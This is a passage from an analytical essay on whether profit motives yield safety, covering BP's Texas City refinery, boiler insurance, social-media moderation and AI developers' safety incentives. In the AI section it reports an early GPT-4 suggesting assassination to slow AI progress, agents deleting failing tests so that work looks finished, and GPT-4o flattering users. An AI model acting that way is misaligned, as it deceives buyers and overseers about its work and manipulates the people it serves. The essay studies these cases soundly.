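Bonuses depended on the same figures. Cost measures determined half of the refinery's bonus and safety determined a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Until 2003, the bonus formula also included the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, after managers dropped it from the formula. Over the same period, leaks and other accidental releases rose by 52 percent, from 399 a year to 607. The timing suggests that the change to the bonus contributed, but it can't explain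 all of this because budgets were also tight.

Many people saw the danger. In a survey a few months before the explosion, workers described managers as "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants who ran the survey noted that managers could more easily put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Senior executives had considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

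OSHA similarly concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and carried out very few thorough process-safety inspections. After the explosion, it fined BP a record $21 million, but the financial losses from the disaster were far larger, at more than $1.5 billion.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that maintenance spending at BP's refinery rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, and that in an industry comparison, the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar sites. But much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A refinery that repairs things only when they fail can spend a lot on maintenance and still be dangerous, so a lack of money is too simple an explanation.

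In 2007, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, including Texas City, and found that relying on injury rates had kept BP from seeing the risks clearly. British investigators had already told BP much the same after accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

BP was rich enough to pay for the disaster, so the limits of liability don't explain its failure to prevent it. Prevention would very probably have been in the company's interest. But the people making the cuts were judged on this year's costs and injuries, and somebody else would probably have to deal with an explosion.

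After the explosion, BP promised to get rid of every drum of that kind and to move trailers away from hazardous areas, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. A disaster can also make other companies more careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues) examines American coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower and productivity was 11 percent lower. Using standard estimates of the value of a life, the researchers calculate that the lost output cost about two and a half times what the extra safety was worth.

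### Can insurers price a disaster?

One answer is insurance, because an insurer covers enough plants to learn from rare accidents. If each boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year, an owner with one boiler will probably never see it happen. An insurer that covers 20,000 boilers sees about 20 explosions a year and soon learns which designs and habits cause them. If an explosion costs $100,000, the insurer expects to pay $100 a year per boiler. A $20 inspection that halves the risk saves it $50, so the insurer will send an inspector even if the owner is careless.

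Steam boilers were once notorious for deadly explosions. In 1865, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year and sold inspection along with insurance. It had a financial reason to prevent explosions and took that reason more seriously than any individual owner would have. Owners who wanted insurance had to let its inspectors in.

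Laws were still needed alongside insurance. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for how manufacturers must build boilers, and engineers drew up a national code that other states adopted. These rules also applied to owners who didn't buy insurance and so had no insurer to inspect their boilers.

Boilers were also an easy case for insurers because there were many of them, they were fairly alike, and they exploded often enough for insurers to learn from the explosions. Refineries are few and complicated, and each one changes as its owner alters equipment and staffing. An insurer can still send engineers to look for a missing flare or a broken gauge, but it has much less evidence for setting premiums and may not notice that a training department has shrunk.

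Insurance also helps only if the premium reflects how careful the customer is. Aldrich reports that small firms paid much the same premium for workers' compensation whatever their accident record, so the new laws had little effect on them. When disasters are rare, an insurer can learn almost nothing about the risk from even a large firm's record, because nearly every firm has a clean one. Insurers also care about harm only up to the policy limit. If a company buys $500 million of cover for an accident that could do $10 billion of damage, nobody involved has priced the other $9.5 billion.

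Large companies can also choose not to buy insurance. Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith described in 1993 how BP had decided to insure many of its smaller losses and bear the largest ones itself. BP's managers thought they understood the company's risks better than insurers did, and that the insurance market was too small to cover its biggest losses reliably. The decision may have made financial sense, but it left fewer outsiders with money at stake in the safety of BP's refineries.

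## When the paying customer changes: content moderation

An insurer has a reason to make a refinery safer because the insurer pays for any explosions. Advertisers have had a similar influence over social networks because they supply most of the money and don't want their brands beside threats and slurs. But Twitter now has an owner who is willing to lose advertisers, and the US government has made it risky for advertising agencies to act together.

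The harm here falls mainly on the people whom abusive posts attack. The safer option is harder to identify than it was with coal or bombs, because people disagree about which posts do harm, and mistaken removals silence people who did nothing wrong.

### Why platforms remove posts at all

American law mostly lets platforms decide what to remove. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over posts they remove in good faith. The penalty term $L$ in the decision rule is therefore near zero for most abuse, so platforms that remove it anyway must be saving money or following a norm.

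The people who wrote the early moderation rules describe acting on both commercial motives and principle. Nicole Wong, who took charge of YouTube's rules after Google bought the site in 2006, wanted the largest possible audience but also believed in free speech. In 2007, YouTube removed a video of four men beating a prisoner because of its violence, but restored it after learning that an Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police brutality.

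Facebook's moderators initially worked from about a page of rules and deleted whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who drafted a much longer set, explained that Facebook makes billions from a huge number of interactions that are each worth almost nothing. By this reasoning, the company loses money if abuse drives people away, but also if it deletes so much that people stop posting.

Twitter's managers at first refused to police posts except in limited circumstances. They tightened the rules in 2015, after harassment campaigns against women in the video game industry caused an outcry. User growth was also stalling, and many people blamed the abuse. Both the norm against harassment and Twitter's financial interest favored stricter rules, so the change doesn't show which mattered more.

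### What advertisers wanted

In March 2017, The Times of London reported that YouTube was running ads for well-known brands beside extremist videos. The British government, AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and many others withdrew their advertising. YouTube hired more reviewers and took down more videos, but it also stopped placing ads on many videos it left online. Moving an ad away from an abusive video gives advertisers the distance they are paying for, but it doesn't protect anyone the video attacks.

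In 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. The next year, civil rights groups organised a boycott of Facebook over hate speech, and more than 1,000 companies paused their ads in July. But Facebook had over nine million advertisers, most of them small, and its revenue from July to September was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier. That September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with GARM on shared definitions of harmful content. The boycott may have helped bring about the agreement, even though it cost Facebook little.

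This pressure seems to have removed less hate speech than the platforms' rules implied. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected all the public tweets from one day in September 2022, had native speakers label a sample of 540,000, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80 percent of the hateful tweets were. After allowing for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely, while hate speech showed no significant difference.

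Elon Musk bought Twitter about five weeks after that day, so he may have been responsible for some of this leniency. But by an earlier estimate, Twitter had removed only 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets from 2020 after a month.

Scams may be easier to recognise than hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that no automated system could reliably tell hate speech from merely offensive language. But the systems could rank tweets well enough for human reviewers to start with the worst, and the researchers estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80 percent of users' exposure to hate in English for about 1.3 percent of its annual revenue. If abuse was costing Twitter much more than that in lost users and advertisers, its managers missed a large saving, but it seems at least as likely that the saving was small.

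### Does abuse cost a platform money?

Some evidence suggests that abuse makes money. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notice, and continued for six weeks. It hid any post, comment or reply that an algorithm predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was 7 percent of what the group would have seen.

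People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9 percent. They saw 27 percent fewer ads there and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. A platform that did the same for everyone would have to charge more for each ad to break even:

| | Fall in ads seen | Price rise needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 27% | 37% |
| Twitter | 6% | 6% |

Advertisers might pay a premium for a cleaner site, but 37 percent is a lot, and the researchers suspect that advertisers don't respond much to toxicity.

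Other websites and users also got part of the benefit. The group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media. Their posts and comments became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, which presumably made those sites more pleasant for people outside the experiment. A platform gets only part of that gain, much as a gas company may pay for a repair that saves another company's gas.

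People don't necessarily enjoy what holds their attention. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they would need higher pay to read hateful posts again. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a rival to Twitter, a feed that gave less weight to extreme users and toxic posts reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the site less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026). Such a feed is good for users, but a platform that sells advertising earns money from the time they spend on it.

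A larger experiment on recommendation algorithms in India, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), also found that users shared less toxic content mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall. But people may browse less when an algorithm stops choosing posts for them, whether or not the posts are toxic.

None of these experiments could count people who had already left because of abuse, or who had never joined. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited heavy users, who probably tolerate toxicity better than most. If a cleaner site attracted enough new people, moderation could be profitable even if existing users spent less time there.

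### Advertisers and subscribers

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, study how a platform's choice depends on whether advertisers or users pay. In their model, posts range from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). Each person writes posts at one level $x$ and dislikes reading anything more extreme. If the platform bans everything above $m$, anyone whose posts it bans leaves, and the others get

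$$v - \frac{m^2 - x^2}{2}$$

from reading, where $v$ is what reading would be worth with nothing objectionable on the site. People also enjoy posting in the full model, but leaving that out keeps the sums simple. With $v = 0.32$, the most profitable choices are:

| Platform | Bans posts above | Fee | Share of people who join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, without moderation | no limit | 0 | 40% |
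| Free, funded by advertising | 0.80 | 0 | 80% |
| Funded by subscriptions | 0.46 | 0.21 | 46% |

The platform that sells advertising wants as many people as possible, so it bans just enough to make the mildest person willing to join. The subscription platform wants the highest total fee revenue, so it bans more, because people will pay more for a milder site.

A subscription platform isn't always stricter than one funded by advertising. Liu and colleagues show that when people enjoy posting more, a subscription platform may not moderate at all in cases where an ad-funded one still would. The fee then keeps out people with moderate views, which leaves the site more extreme. So a social network that moves from advertisers to subscribers could become safer or more harmful, depending on what its users want.

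The model leaves out advertisers' fear of appearing beside abuse, which would give an ad-funded platform another reason to moderate. Liu and colleagues also find that such a platform may not want better moderation technology, because more accurate removal can shrink its audience. When it does moderate, it is less strict than would be best for society. A subscription platform is stricter than would be best, so depending on paying users does not reliably lead to the right amount of moderation either.

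### Twitter becomes X

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, promising fewer restrictions on speech and fewer spam bots, and later renamed it X. Most of the staff, including many who worked on safety, soon left through layoffs and resignations, and the company disbanded its outside advisory council on moderation.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) tracked English posts from January 2022 to June 2023 that contained common slurs and that an algorithm rated as toxic. The weekly number of these posts was about 50 percent higher after Musk bought the platform. Overall posting rose by 8 percent, so their share of all posts grew by about 38 percent. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, from about 115 a week in the sample to 418.

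The increase in hate speech began just before Musk took over, so layoffs can't have started it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have anticipated looser rules, but they make no causal claim. Still, hate speech stayed high for months afterwards, which would be surprising if the increase had been only a burst of excitement about the purchase.

Many advertisers left or cut their spending. In July 2023, Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, and in November he told advertisers that they couldn't blackmail him with money. He accepted a large financial penalty for moderating less. His motive may have been partly financial, since moderators are expensive and he hoped to earn more from subscriptions. But he also described free speech as a principle worth losing money for. The norm term $n$ in the decision rule can therefore be negative when an owner will pay to avoid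 the option that others consider safer.

The advertisers' disapproval may not have lasted either. According to figures that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, the average price of a thousand ad views on the site fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Prices don't show how many ads X sold, so its revenue may have recovered less than prices did.

### Meta's changes

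In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US programme of fact-checking by outside organisations. It also loosened its rules on speech about topics such as immigration and gender. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta would generally wait for users to report other violations.

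Meta said it wanted to allow more free expression and reduce wrongful removals. It had been removing millions of posts a day and thought 10 to 20 percent of these removals might be mistakes. Civil liberties groups had complained about such mistakes for years. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, welcomed the promise of fewer wrongful removals, which had reportedly included LGBTQ+ content, but was concerned about the new rules on hateful conduct. Critics suspected that Meta wanted to please Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. Scanning fewer posts also reduces computing costs, so part of the financial incentive now favoured less moderation.

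In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. But a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve.

Meta's figures show modest changes in harm. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports small increases in early 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15 percent in late 2025 to 0.20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributes to world events. Most other categories stayed level, and nudity became rarer. About 9 percent of Facebook's removals were still mistakes. However, these figures measure violations of Meta's own rules, so they exclude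 insults that the company now allows.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that favours stricter moderation, found a much larger change. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, half from each party, in the six months before and after the new policy. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts, which look less dramatic once we divide them by the total number of comments:

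| | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, while bullying didn't become more common. The rest of the increase came from the larger number of comments. Meta had also started recommending more political content, which probably contributed, but a new president and Congress had just taken office, so people had more to argue about. The classification was only about 79 percent accurate, a serious weakness when roughly one comment in a thousand is a threat. The total number of abusive comments matters more to the lawmakers than the rate.

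Meta told the magazine Wired that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be true, because comments aimed at politicians are a tiny and unusually angry share of what people post on Facebook.

Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, one of the groups behind the 2020 boycott, warned that Meta could lose advertising because of the new approach. Meta's 2025 results showed little sign of this, as revenue grew by about a fifth to roughly $200 billion. The boycott had already shown how little Facebook depends on any particular group of advertisers. X was much more vulnerable to losing them.

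Dropping moderation was also easy. A company needs only an afternoon to raise the threshold at which its software removes posts, so $k$ is close to zero. Rebuilding a safety team takes much longer, as the Pentagon found with its civilian-protection staff.

### Advertisers lose their alliance

X sued GARM and several advertisers in August 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Two days later, the World Federation of Advertisers announced it would halt GARM's activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

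Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026, finding that X's allegations wouldn't amount to an antitrust claim even if they were true (MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* quotes the opinion). But X still got rid of GARM. *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (Sriram, 2026) reports that when the two sides settled in July, the federation said it would neither revive GARM nor create a similar programme.

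The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, went further. In September 2025, it imposed conditions on the merger of two large advertising agencies, Omnicom and IPG. In April 2026, it accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding through GARM and another trade body to set a common "brand safety floor", below which a website would get no advertising. All three settled without admitting liability. Havas later settled too, which the FTC says puts all of the "Big Six" agencies under similar orders.

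The April orders bar the agencies for ten years from agreeing with each other on common brand-safety standards or restricting advertising because of a publisher's political views. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) explains that an advertiser can still tell its own agency which sites to avoid, but the agency can't offer that list to other clients.

Coordination matters because one advertiser seldom spends enough on a platform to make moderation worth its cost. Suppose moderation costs a platform $15 million a year and each advertiser spends $10 million there. Losing one advertiser would cost the platform less than moderation does, but losing two would cost it more. An advertiser deciding alone may also stay because it doubts that leaving will achieve anything.

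The FTC argues that agencies should compete to offer the best brand-safety tools instead of agreeing on one standard, and that their agreement cut off money to disfavoured political viewpoints. This concern is reasonable, because the six companies have so much power over which news sites can make money. The agencies' first categories, such as piracy and spam, were uncontroversial, but in 2022 they added misinformation, which is much harder to define fairly. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that the order on Omnicom focused on boycotts and ignored the merger's far more likely effects on competition.

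The FTC's action weakened an incentive to moderate without changing platforms' costs or advertisers' preferences. Legal pressure can therefore make safety gains that depend on commercial incentives less durable as well as more durable.

### What the platforms kept removing

Platforms have kept fighting spam and fake accounts, which have few political defenders. Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Fake accounts don't buy anything, so advertisers won't knowingly pay to reach them. Both Meta's new policy and the FTC's orders make an exception for fraud.

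But a commercial reason to remove something doesn't guarantee that it will be removed. Musk had promised to defeat the spam bots, yet Hickey and colleagues found that inauthentic accounts were no less active, and posts promoting cryptocurrencies increased sharply.

The incentive also reverses when a fraudster buys ads, because the platform then earns money from a scam that would otherwise cost it money. In November 2025, journalists reported that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

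Some removals are compulsory even in the United States. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and since May 2026 it has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. The law had wide support in both parties while the same government was attacking other kinds of moderation.

### Europe's backstop

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to act on reports of illegal content, assess the risks their services create, and let users appeal removals. It doesn't require them to remove everything advertisers dislike. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

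The act seems to have slowed Meta's changes in Europe. In its report on the second half of 2025, updated in June 2026, Meta said it was still evaluating whether to apply them there. Meta also changed the schedule of its worldwide transparency reports, partly to match the act's requirements, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The fine was for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate record of its ads and denying researchers access to data, not for leaving hate speech online. In January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. The US government opposes the act, and in December 2025 it barred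 Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country.

An earlier German law suggests that large fines aren't enough by themselves. In 2022, when Tonneau and colleagues took their sample, platforms could be fined up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal posts in Germany. The researchers estimated that preventing 80 percent of exposure to hateful German tweets would cost about $21 million, yet they found no sign that Twitter removed hateful tweets more often in some languages than in others. The comparison is imperfect because the law covered only illegal posts that users had reported, and Twitter could hide a post in Germany while leaving it visible elsewhere.

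The size of the fine matters less than the chance of having to pay it. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost of moderating English content at 1.3 percent of revenue. A platform that cared only about money would pay for that much moderation if it expected more than a 13 percent chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. While regulators take years over each case, it might reasonably expect the chance to be much lower.

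Regulators and researchers also need data to know whether a platform is complying. Hickey and colleagues lost access to X's data during their study, and their count of hate speech stops in June 2023.

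## AI safety features that customers pay for

Advertisers buy attention from a social network and require moderation only as a condition of the sale, whereas AI companies sell their systems' behaviour. A business that pays for a coding assistant wants it to follow instructions and not make things up. Some of the work that makes AI safer should therefore earn back its cost, though other safety work protects only people who will never be customers.

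### Taxes and windfalls

*Alignment* means making an AI system behave as intended. An *alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to achieve this. An *alignment windfall* is a measure that a developer expects will make AI safer and raise its own profit in the near term, perhaps within a year. In the decision rule $d + L + n + k > 0$, the saving $d$ is negative for a tax and positive for a windfall. The same measure can be either, depending on who is buying. A filter that slows a chatbot is a tax if it brings in no customers, but a windfall if hospitals won't buy the chatbot without it.

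The case for relying on profitable safety gains assumes that the best AI will be worth so much that companies will treat any safety measure that raises costs or weakens performance as an inefficiency to remove. It also assumes that newcomers may care less about safety than today's leaders do. Profitable safety gains survive this pressure because even a greedy company wants them. In the best imaginable case, somebody would find a technique that made AI reliably safe and also improved it so much that nobody could compete without it.

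Companies may be missing windfalls because startups often plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. Porter and van der Linde made a similar argument about factories and their waste.

Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, has built its business around a feature that may also make AI safer. Its software breaks a task such as a literature review into small steps that people can check, instead of asking one large model for the answer. Its customers' reputations depend on what they publish, so they have no use for a tool whose answers only sound plausible.

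Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds with safer products gives its rivals a reason to copy them. Rivals have copied at least its written policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the policy, the first of its kind from any company, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted something similar.

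### What training on human ratings achieved

The main historical example of a safety windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Companies adopted the method because it turned a program that continued text into an assistant that answered questions.

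It also made the assistants less dangerous. An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI would have had trouble selling that version to schools and banks.

But a developer can use RLHF to train for helpfulness without training for harmlessness. If it told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, it would still get a useful assistant, and some customers would prefer that assistant because it refused less. So most of RLHF's commercial benefit may come from helpfulness, while refusals reduce it.

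A safety gain that comes as a side effect is more durable when the developer can't sell the useful part of the product without the safe part. A developer selling an accurate research assistant has to keep it accurate, but can remove its refusal to discuss nerve gas and keep everything else.

RLHF also teaches a model to avoid only what raters recognise as bad, so it can't correct flaws they miss, and it encourages flaws they like. Because RLHF makes models more useful, people build and use more of them, so total harm could rise even if each answer is safer.

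### Who gains from each feature

The commercial case for a safety feature depends on who benefits from it:

| Who gains | Examples | What would weaken the incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | Accuracy, following instructions, not cheating on tasks | Buyers can't see the difference, or prefer a cheaper product |
| The developer, through its reputation | Refusing abusive or embarrassing requests | The public stops minding, or refusals annoy too many customers |
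| Only outsiders | Safeguards against biological weapons, protection against loss of control | The incentive is weak to begin with |

Buyers can't always tell whether an AI system has the traits they want. Hardly anyone wants to pay for faked work, but when a system cheats successfully, the work looks finished. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, its owner may not find out for months. Buyers can reward honesty only if they can check it, so public tests of honesty should strengthen developers' incentive to provide it. Some buyers may also accept a higher risk of cheating for a lower price.

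Damage to a company's reputation can be expensive. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value after its new chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. A good reputation also helps a company hire people who care about safety. But the public punishes failures that are embarrassing and easy to see, which aren't always the most dangerous ones.

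Customers gain almost nothing more than anyone else from features that protect outsiders. A biology student who has paid for a model with a weapons filter is no safer from a pandemic than other people, and the filter may block her homework by mistake. Still, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

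For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies. The grades for the top four companies suggest that they handle present harms better than the risk of losing control of much more capable AI:

| | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D- | F |

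The other five companies all got an F for existential safety, and two of them also failed on current harms. We'd expect this pattern if companies mainly fix problems that drive customers away. But nobody yet knows how to keep control of an AI far more capable than people, so companies would probably get worse grades for existential safety than for current harms even if they had every incentive to try. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns.

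### How much safety a profit-seeking firm buys

Tsoy imagines a market in which nobody values safety for its own sake. Several travel agencies use the same company's language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model's provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add before competing for customers.

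Accidents add $b/s^\beta$ to an agency's cost for each unit it sells, where $s$ is again the effective amount of safety data, $b$ the cost of accidents to the agency, and $\beta$ how fast accidents decline with more data.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others, which raises its own profit at their expense. With five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each one chooses about 76 percent more safety data than would be best for them jointly.

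More competitors don't always make AI safer. In the same formulas, going from two agencies to five reduces the amount of safety each one chooses by about 22 percent, because each agency sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer.

The provider may do too little training because its fees recover only part of the benefit. Suppose an extra dollar of training would save each of five agencies 30 cents, or $1.50 in total. If the provider can recover only half of this through higher fees, it gets 75 cents for its dollar and doesn't do the training. Even if it did a little more, the chatbots might not become safer, because as long as the agencies are still adding their own training, they cut back by the same effective amount.

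A one-firm simplification of the model shows what happens when accidents become cheaper for the firm. The firm sells $Q$ units, pays $\lambda$ for each piece of safety data, and minimises

$$\frac{Qb}{s^\beta} + \lambda s$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives Tsoy's formula for safety data again, with $Q$ in place of $A$, so the amount of data is proportional to $b^{1/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the results are:

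| Private cost of accidents | Safety data | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 63 | 126 |
| 10 | 22 | 215 |
| 1 | 5 | 464 |

If accidents cost the firm half as much, perhaps because its customers have stopped complaining, it buys about 37 percent less safety data and the accident rate rises by about 26 percent. So this kind of safety declines gradually, as training did at mines during booms. But a developer can switch off a filter for questions about biological weapons, which ends that protection all at once.

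If the firm sells twice as much, it buys more safety data, and the accident rate falls by 21 percent. But the total number of accidents still rises by 59 percent because the product is used more.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes. The firms in it learn from errors common enough to follow a smooth curve, but a catastrophe that has never happened produces no complaints or bills for them to learn from. Similarly, BP's managers at Texas City saw a good injury record until the explosion.

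### When customers like the harmful version

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had started to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, which weakened the training signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Users soon mocked the new version publicly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

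The kind of feedback that had made chatbots useful also made this chatbot flatter people, because people often rate flattery highly. OpenAI then had a reason to reverse the change, to protect its reputation. The reversal came quickly because anyone could post a screenshot of the chatbot praising a terrible business plan. Milder flattery might have pleased users without embarrassing the company.

Even after this episode, many users missed GPT-4o's warmth when OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025 with GPT-5, which the company said flattered people less. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. People may have valued the warmth for good reasons, but their protests show that a developer can lose goodwill by making a chatbot less ingratiating.

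Companion chatbots create a sharper conflict between safety and revenue because their makers sell emotional attachment. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters for hours. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, and other families later sued. In late 2025, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

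Character.AI had added some protections for teenagers earlier, but it took this costlier step only after the lawsuits and a public outcry. In the decision rule, $d$ was negative because the company earns money from the time people spend on its service, so only a large $L$ or serious damage to its reputation could justify the change. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). Whatever caused the bankruptcy, a bankrupt company has little left to pay the people it has harmed.

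### A customer that wants fewer limits

A large customer can also ask a developer to remove a safety feature. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), courts found in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation for this refusal.

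This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue to keep a limit. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the label also threatened its business with other defence suppliers. Anthropic's motive may not have been purely moral, since a public refusal could attract staff and customers who dislike surveillance. But the company couldn't have been sure this would make up for the loss.

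The rulings protect a company's right to refuse, but they can't make the Pentagon buy from it. The government made it more expensive for a company to insist on a standard, as it did with the FTC's orders on advertising agencies. The Pentagon can also turn to other suppliers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

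Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons after giving up a much broader limit. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to the attack on the school in Minab. If that report is right, the two limits didn't protect the children, because the attack involved a use that Anthropic allowed.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risks committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if they were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability and it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in February, no longer contains this commitment.

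Anthropic blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The promise to pause was a norm that Anthropic had set for itself. No customer had paid for it, so it wasn't a safety gain that came as a side effect. It was also conditional. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. The revision shows that people who distrust safety gains from cost savings can't assume that a written commitment will last longer.

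Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it promises to maintain those filters whatever its rivals do. But it weakened its promises about future measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models. It now lists those measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

The lock-in view predicts this difference, because Anthropic had already built the filters and trained staff to run them, while it would still have to pay for the stronger security. But sunk costs can't be the whole explanation, because a filter costs money every day and annoys some customers, and the company could turn it off quickly.

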